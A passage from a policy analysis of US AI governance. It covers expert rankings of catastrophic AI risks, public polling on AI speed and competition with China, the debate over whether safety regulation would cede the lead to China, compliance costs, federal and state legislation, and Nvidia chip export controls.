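| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race for an advantage and release unsafe AI as a result. "Power centralization" is similar to power concentration but also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

These figures are only weak evidence for any particular order. The severity scores are almost identical, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily. The interval for competitive dynamics includes the central estimates for the other three risks. Another panel of similar experts could easily have ranked the risks differently.

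The severity scale also counts very different harms as catastrophic, from a $100 billion loss to permanent authoritarian rule across the world. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose that much in a year of unemployment. Saeri and colleagues accept that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, in which case the scale understates the danger of power centralization. Probabilities are also much lower when the threshold for catastrophe is higher. In forecasting tournaments that set it at about 800 million deaths, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

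### Which risks could policy reduce?

The experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by nearly three fifths, but the chance from power centralization by only about two fifths. This suggests that they thought competitive dynamics were more tractable. Power centralization started slightly higher, so the difference can't be explained by Saeri and colleagues' point that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

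Some of the experts' comments fit this interpretation. One thought a little coordination could make the race between companies less intense. For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company that set minimum safety standards for all of them. This expert was less certain about competition between countries. Another called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits.

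However, the mitigation scenario leaves out part of the problem, because it assumes that companies and governments take precautions despite the pressure to race. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another an international treaty. They did not ask how well any particular measure would work, so a legislator can't use the results to predict the effect of a three-month wait between models.

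### The experts' top concerns

All the experts could also name up to three of the 24 risks as their biggest worries, including risks outside their own field. If each expert had picked three at random, about 12.5 percent of them would have chosen any given risk.

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
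| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics did not make the top five, despite its high severity score. But racing is both a risk and a cause of other risks, so an expert who thought that haste would lead to a cyberattack could reasonably have chosen either competitive dynamics or cyberattacks.

The study cannot show whether racing by companies or racing by states matters more, because its definition of competitive dynamics combines the two. It also has no category for a rival nation's lead in AI. A Chinese cyberattack on American hospitals would fall under weapons and cyberattacks, the same category as an attack by a lone criminal. Chinese domination of other countries might fall under power centralization, along with domination by an American company.

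The panel is also unlikely to represent all AI experts. About 79 percent of those who gave their region came from North America or Europe and only 8 percent from Asia, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese experts rank the risks. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, and none of their questions mentioned China.

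| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
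| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS News and Quinnipiac both asked in September what US companies should do. In the CBS News poll, 55 percent wanted them to stop or slow down, compared with 77 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the delay and a point at which it would end. The pollsters also used different methods, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

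Someone can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. In the three polls that asked about the pace of AI, 54 to 59 percent of Republicans said it was moving too fast, but only 41 percent of Republicans told CBS News that companies should stop or slow down.

The alternatives a question offers can matter even more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent did. The institute advocates AI regulation, and its respondents came from panels that anyone could join, but neither fact explains a 42-point difference within the same poll.

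### When the question mentions China

Few people choose speed over safety when the question doesn't mention a rival. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 9 percent of adults wanted the government to prioritise developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant weaker rules on safety and data security. About 80 percent wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation, and 76 percent chose safety while 12 percent chose innovation.

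Support for speed is somewhat higher when a question presents China as the reason for it. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About two in ten chose to advance rapidly, and eight in ten chose the careful approach.

In or before 2024, America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling group, found better evidence that China changes people's minds by asking the same people twice. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who preferred policies for developing it as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 percent. That was still a minority, and a warning about AI accidents might have moved people in the other direction. In the same poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI development,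 so some people who want to slow down may doubt that China would do the same.

Voters face a harder choice when safety might mean the United States falls behind. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters conducted from 3 to 7 April. A majority wanted stricter rules even if that might give China the lead, and more Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in a September Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63 percent of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

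One explanation for the difference is that people can support stricter rules without expecting them to slow development much. Swartz and Goddard also describe questions that don't specify how far behind the United States would fall. A voter might accept losing three months of the lead but not three years.

Many voters want both AI safety and a US lead in AI. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, which Swartz also describes, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted to preserve the US lead and slow China's AI development. An official could therefore cite public support either for stricter rules or for staying ahead of China.

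### How much does the lead matter to people?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes the public's answer to whether the US must win as "a resounding yes", based on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. Pew Research Center's more recent *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports more modest support. Of 3,488 adults, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 percent thought it somewhat important. Leading was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to hold this view as those under 30.

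Competition with China also ranks fairly low when people rate several goals separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

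Many Americans are also mistaken about who is ahead. In the Pew Research Center poll, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although most evidence suggests the United States leads by four to nine months. This makes answers to questions about losing the lead hard to interpret. Someone who believes China is already ahead might think there is no lead to lose, or might oppose a delay because the United States needs to catch up.

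### Whom do people trust?

In the AI Policy Institute poll, 62 percent wanted the government to lead in setting safety standards and 24 percent wanted companies to. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that even among Trump's voters, only 13 percent thought the government should stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted strict regulations or broad principles.

People can want the government to regulate AI without trusting the politicians who would do it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. This is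 encouraging for supporters of outside evaluators such as METR, but people might trust these evaluators less if they shared Karpf's doubts about how independent an evaluator can be inside a company.

### Experts, the public and officials

Experts and voters broadly agree about who should deal with the risks. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 54 percent gave responsibility to the technology industry and 51 percent to the federal government.

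Experts' and voters' main worries seem to differ more. Voters want the government to protect jobs about as much as they want it to keep AI under human control, while experts most often chose weapons, cyberattacks and power centralization as top concerns. But the experts chose the risks most likely to cause harm within five years, while the voters rated goals for the government. None of the poll questions described here asked about power centralization, so they cannot show whether voters fear it less than experts do.

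Little comparable data exists on officials' views. Only 12 members of the expert panel worked in government, and Saeri and colleagues reported the panel's answers only in aggregate. Public statements are a poor substitute, because officials also use them to win votes and put pressure on other countries. Trump's position is at least clear. Hendrix reports that he rejected calls for a slowdown in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

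Officials who disagree with most voters about AI may lose few votes over it. In September, 71 percent of respondents said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But Navigator Research found that voters gave AI lower priority than inflation and the economy.

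## The argument that regulation would hand China the lead

Many opponents of AI regulation in the United States argue that it would help China win the race. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules slow US AI companies.
2. Chinese companies will not slow down too.
3. The US lead is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

All four claims have to be true of the same rule. Regulation can delay a company by three days or by six months, depending on the rule, but only the longer delay could use up most of a US lead of four to nine months.

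### The argument in US politics

Mark Zuckerberg used an early version of this argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. According to Transformer, he warned that if the United States held back technologies like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing, which the AI Now Institute quotes, contained the same argument against breaking up Facebook.

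In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, though perhaps not because of China. The main reason he gave was that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

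OpenAI made this argument in March 2025, in its submission to the federal government on the planned AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI argued that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government instead. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, and OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also cited foreign rivals, but it did so to ask for more electricity, warning that developers might otherwise have to move abroad.

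Two months later the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the suspension, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the suspension from the bill.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress by issuing an executive order, described in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) points out, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress. It joined xAI's lawsuit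 against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In July 2026, a new federal proposal still singled out Colorado's original rules, although the state had already repealed them, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after the order, other states were regulating AI more than before.

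Later proposals in Congress would override state laws but also put federal duties on companies. The House draft of June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that this did too little. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft goes further. It includes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

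| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year suspension | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Legal pressure on states | None |
| June 2026 | House draft | Three-year bar on laws targeting model development | Address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override | Duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models |

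AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A rival network, Public First, supports AI regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

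The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature and who lost his primary.

The industry did worse in November. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losing candidates. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to opposition to data centres, so these results do not show that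 voters reject the argument about China.

### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of the argument changing federal policy came in May 2026. Trump had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch him sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also gives this as his reason.

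According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review of new models could turn into compulsory licensing, slow US companies and hand China the lead. Lennett (2026) names Musk and Zuckerberg among those who had pressured the White House overnight. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reports that, besides security, industry advocates also feared that slower releases would reduce profits.

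The draft order was mild. Most of it directed the government to strengthen its own computer security. Developers could choose to give officials access to a powerful model before release, so that officials could find and fix the security flaws it exposed. The order explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). It was almost identical to the draft, except that it cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30 (LaCasse, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*). The argument about China therefore delayed the order and probably helped to shorten the review, but it did not stop the policy.

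### Who benefits from the race narrative

*When the Chips are Down*, a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. It traces what companies and investors said about the race and which policies they were seeking, using evidence that includes newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, policy submissions and campaign funding. One of the researchers based much of Transformer's article on the study.

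They found that the industry had used the narrative to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Under President Biden, Anthropic and others argued that the race made it essential to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, a different group of companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, had more influence and argued that the race was a reason to deregulate. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

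Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, has concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting domination is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Xi Jinping has also spoken of competition, telling officials in a 2018 speech quoted by Abiri to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". But leading in a technology is a much more ordinary aim than using it to dominate the world.

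A history like this can show that companies used an argument that suited them, but not that decisions such as Newsom's veto would have been different without it. Transformer also has a possible bias, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false. Seat belt manufacturers would profit from a law requiring seat belts, and seat belts do save lives. But a company that wants to avoid regulation would probably warn about China whether or not the warning was true, so the warning is weak evidence by itself and the argument's premises need separate support.

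Some companies have asked to be regulated. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, although two years later he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law, and Amodei now wants compulsory testing and a waiting period. These requests can be self-interested too, since an established company can afford to meet requirements that might keep out a new competitor.

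Framing AI as a race with China can also lead to more regulation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that treating AI as a matter of national security encourages the government to review and even license American models. Officials are likely to want some control over products that companies tell them could decide the balance of power.

### What safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety laws would slow US developers. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for similar tests at a large company, which would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most 0.1 percent of the total.

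People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and a way of checking where chips are, the rules he expected safety advocates to seek next. If the United States can train a model with 10 times as much compute as China's best, a 2 percent increase in cost reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times.

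Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. His estimate can be converted into days if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. He also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might add up. The table includes both cases.

| Extra training cost | US compute advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
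| 20% | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| Ten rules adding 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |

The United States could therefore easily absorb the rules Alexander had in mind, but not an unlimited number of them. He accepted that ten rules adding 10 percent each might change the outcome of a close race.

His training figure is the most doubtful input. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Alexander's $25 million for safety tests would be 5 percent of a $500 million development cost. But a company can use the same testing team for all its models, so it is better to compare the cost of testing with the company's total spending. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, even $250 million a year for safety tests, ten times Alexander's allowance, would be less than 0.4 percent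 of its annual spending.

The three main state laws on frontier AI mostly require the kind of work whose cost Alexander estimated. The table combines details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
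| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every eight minutes. The burden is heavier for a company just above the threshold, because $25 million of testing would be 5 percent of its revenue.

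The European Commission estimated the cost of complying with a much broader law, its AI Act, when it proposed the law in 2021. For a typical "high-risk" system costing about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, it expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 and compliance checks another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5 to 9 percent of the price. The share should be far smaller for a frontier model, which costs thousands of times more, because the cost of writing a safety framework does not rise in proportion.

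Alexander's method works less well for rules that make companies wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported Trump's draft order but accepted that a 90-day review before release is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models within three months. CAISI, the government's testing centre, might not have enough staff to review that many at once, and a queue would lengthen the delay. Ninety days is at least 14 times the loss that Alexander's estimate implies, even if the review costs the company nothing. None of the state requirements in the table makes a company wait before releasing a model.

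### Fifty sets of rules

Companies often complain more about having to follow many different state laws than about any one of them. For frontier developers, the differences are still small. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Compliance becomes harder if states define an incident differently or make conflicting demands.

Laws on the use of AI are a better example of costly regulation. Colorado's 2024 law required institutions that used AI in important decisions to assess every year whether it discriminated, to notify the people affected, and to let them appeal. Alexander, who defends safety rules for frontier developers, thought the law could do real damage. A trillion-dollar company can hire lawyers, but a small business or school might decide not to use AI at all. That would slow diffusion, where he thinks China has the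 best chance of beating the United States.

Some evidence for this comes from banking. Abiri cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage. But Dodd-Frank is a federal law, so this is evidence that rules can burden small firms, not that differences between state laws do.

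The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, calculated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. But privacy laws apply to many businesses, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply fully only to a handful of very large developers.

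State lawsuits may be a greater burden on those developers than state AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated cases accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued in November, making similar claims. OpenAI could face nine judgments that require different changes to the same product. But the eight states relied on general laws against deceptive business practices, so a federal ban on state AI laws might not have stopped them.

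The evidence that state laws conflict is a good argument for one national standard, but not for having no standard, which the House voted for in 2025.

### Can rules help the United States compete?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that governments do not have to choose between digital regulation and innovation. Europe regulates technology more strictly than the United States and has far fewer large technology companies. Bradford, whose work Abiri summarises, attributes this gap less to regulation, which many people blame, than to other differences. European companies find it harder to raise capital, and their founders face harsher bankruptcy laws. Restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets also make it harder to recruit. The timing supports her argument, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when the EU's main privacy law, the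 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018.

Bradford accepts that digital rules have costs, especially for small firms, and those costs can be large. The economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have abused people's data, but probably not all of them did. Rules may therefore reduce innovation even if they explain little of the gap between Europe and the United States.

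Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. One of his examples is the Food and Drug Administration, which took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees for reviews. After that and later reforms, the median fell to about 9.9 months. This suggests that money and deadlines can prevent long queues at a testing agency. But the example compares slow regulation with faster regulation, and a company that could sell a drug without any review would be faster still.

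Senator Chris Murphy argued in June 2025 that the United States needs AI regulation to beat China. According to Axios, he called the claim that regulation would make the country lose the race a "fraud" by companies that only want to make a profit. He wanted the United States to gain the jobs and political power that come with leading the AI market, and businesses abroad to adopt American standards, but he thought neither would happen if the industry got its way. His main evidence was his own meetings with companies, which had supported regulation until Trump returned to office. Their reversal is a good reason to doubt their sincerity, but it isn't evidence that rules would increase US sales.

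Rules could also help in more specific ways. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that large companies may hesitate to use new models whose risks they don't know, so government testing could speed up adoption. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect their models' parameters from theft. If this leads them to improve their security, Chinese spies will find it harder to copy US models. Preventing one theft could preserve more of the US lead than several days of paperwork would take away, although no one has measured how much the disclosures improve security.

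### China's own rules

Sacks defended Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values". Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed it. That is longer than any delay in Trump's draft order.

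Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The government had also softened the draft rules before they took effect by dropping a general licensing requirement. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones.

China's rules are mainly meant to stop models from producing content that the Communist Party dislikes, while the US state laws concentrate on catastrophic accidents and misuse. China therefore accepts some delay to protect what its leaders care about most. But its record does not show that it would match a particular American safety rule, so without an agreement it is still reasonable to assume that China will not slow down.

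### How much the lead is worth

Abiri argues that removing rules to gain speed would not give the United States a lasting advantage, because rivals catch up quickly. On one popular ranking, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. The US lead has since grown again. An opponent of regulation could answer that a country has to keep moving quickly because each advantage is temporary.

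The argument that regulation would hand China the lead is stronger against rules whose delays accumulate. If officials review each finished model for 30 days while the company trains the next one, customers get every model 30 days late, but the delay does not grow. If the company cannot use the finished model for research during the review, it also starts the next model later, and the delay grows with every generation.

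A rule can be worth having even if it reduces the lead. Suppose a disclosure law raises the chance that the United States loses its lead by 0.1 percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 points. Someone who opposes the law because of China must believe that losing the lead would be more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. If a long mandatory delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe by the same amount but raised the chance of losing the lead by 5 points, opposing it would make sense for anyone who thinks losing the lead would be more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe.

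## Selling AI chips to China

Trump agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a chip with nearly seven times the processing power of the best one Nvidia could then sell them. Five months later, he postponed his cybersecurity order because he wanted to protect the US lead over China. Profit and national rivalry conflict in these chip sales because Nvidia earns money by supplying its own country's main competitor.

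### How the controls work

Compute is easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Research and software cross borders in seconds, but an advanced chip is a physical object that very few factories can make. Chinese AI companies call the shortage of chips their critical bottleneck, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). In mid-2025 China had 14 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States 74 percent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

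US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rules now also use memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast the chip can run a trained model.

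| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Huawei 910C | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| *Limit in the January 2026 rule* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

A chip above a threshold needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau normally refuses. Under case-by-case review, it considers each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below both limits from presumed denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets several conditions:

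- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited users such as the military cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.

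The bureau still presumes denial for data centres that Chinese companies own outside China.

Some of these conditions are very hard to enforce. Once chips are in China, a buyer can pass them to someone else or let others use them over the internet. CNAS notes that Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so it is unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report such customers to Washington. Buyers can also use front companies, as Huawei probably did when it obtained nearly three million TSMC chips through Sophgo. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the Commerce Department could rarely prove an exporter's certification false. He concludes that a strict reading of the rule would block most sales, while a loose one would not address the dangers that led to the controls.

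### Changes since 2022

The Biden administration's October 2022 export controls were partly meant to cut China off from advanced AI chips, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. They restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. The government closed this gap in October 2023 when it stopped using the speed of data exchange to identify restricted chips, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory.

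The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Chinese regulators questioned whether the H20 was secure and discouraged companies from buying it.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and CNAS explains that the government can charge an import duty when they enter the US for laboratory testing before going on to China. Trump imposed this 25 percent duty on 14 January 2026, the day after the bureau announced its new licensing policy, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department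 Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Few chips reached China at first. In January, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell. The Chinese government told technology companies to halt their orders, then let a handful of them import some. The US government also considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

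In August China approved deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent. The US had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped these shipments, despite having US approval, and that its forecast included no revenue from them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

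Meanwhile, the administration had turned to a different route, by which Chinese developers can rent American chips in other countries without importing any. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's more advanced Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

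A rule that took effect on 19 November requires suppliers to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, which even a small AI data centre could exceed. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned companies there.

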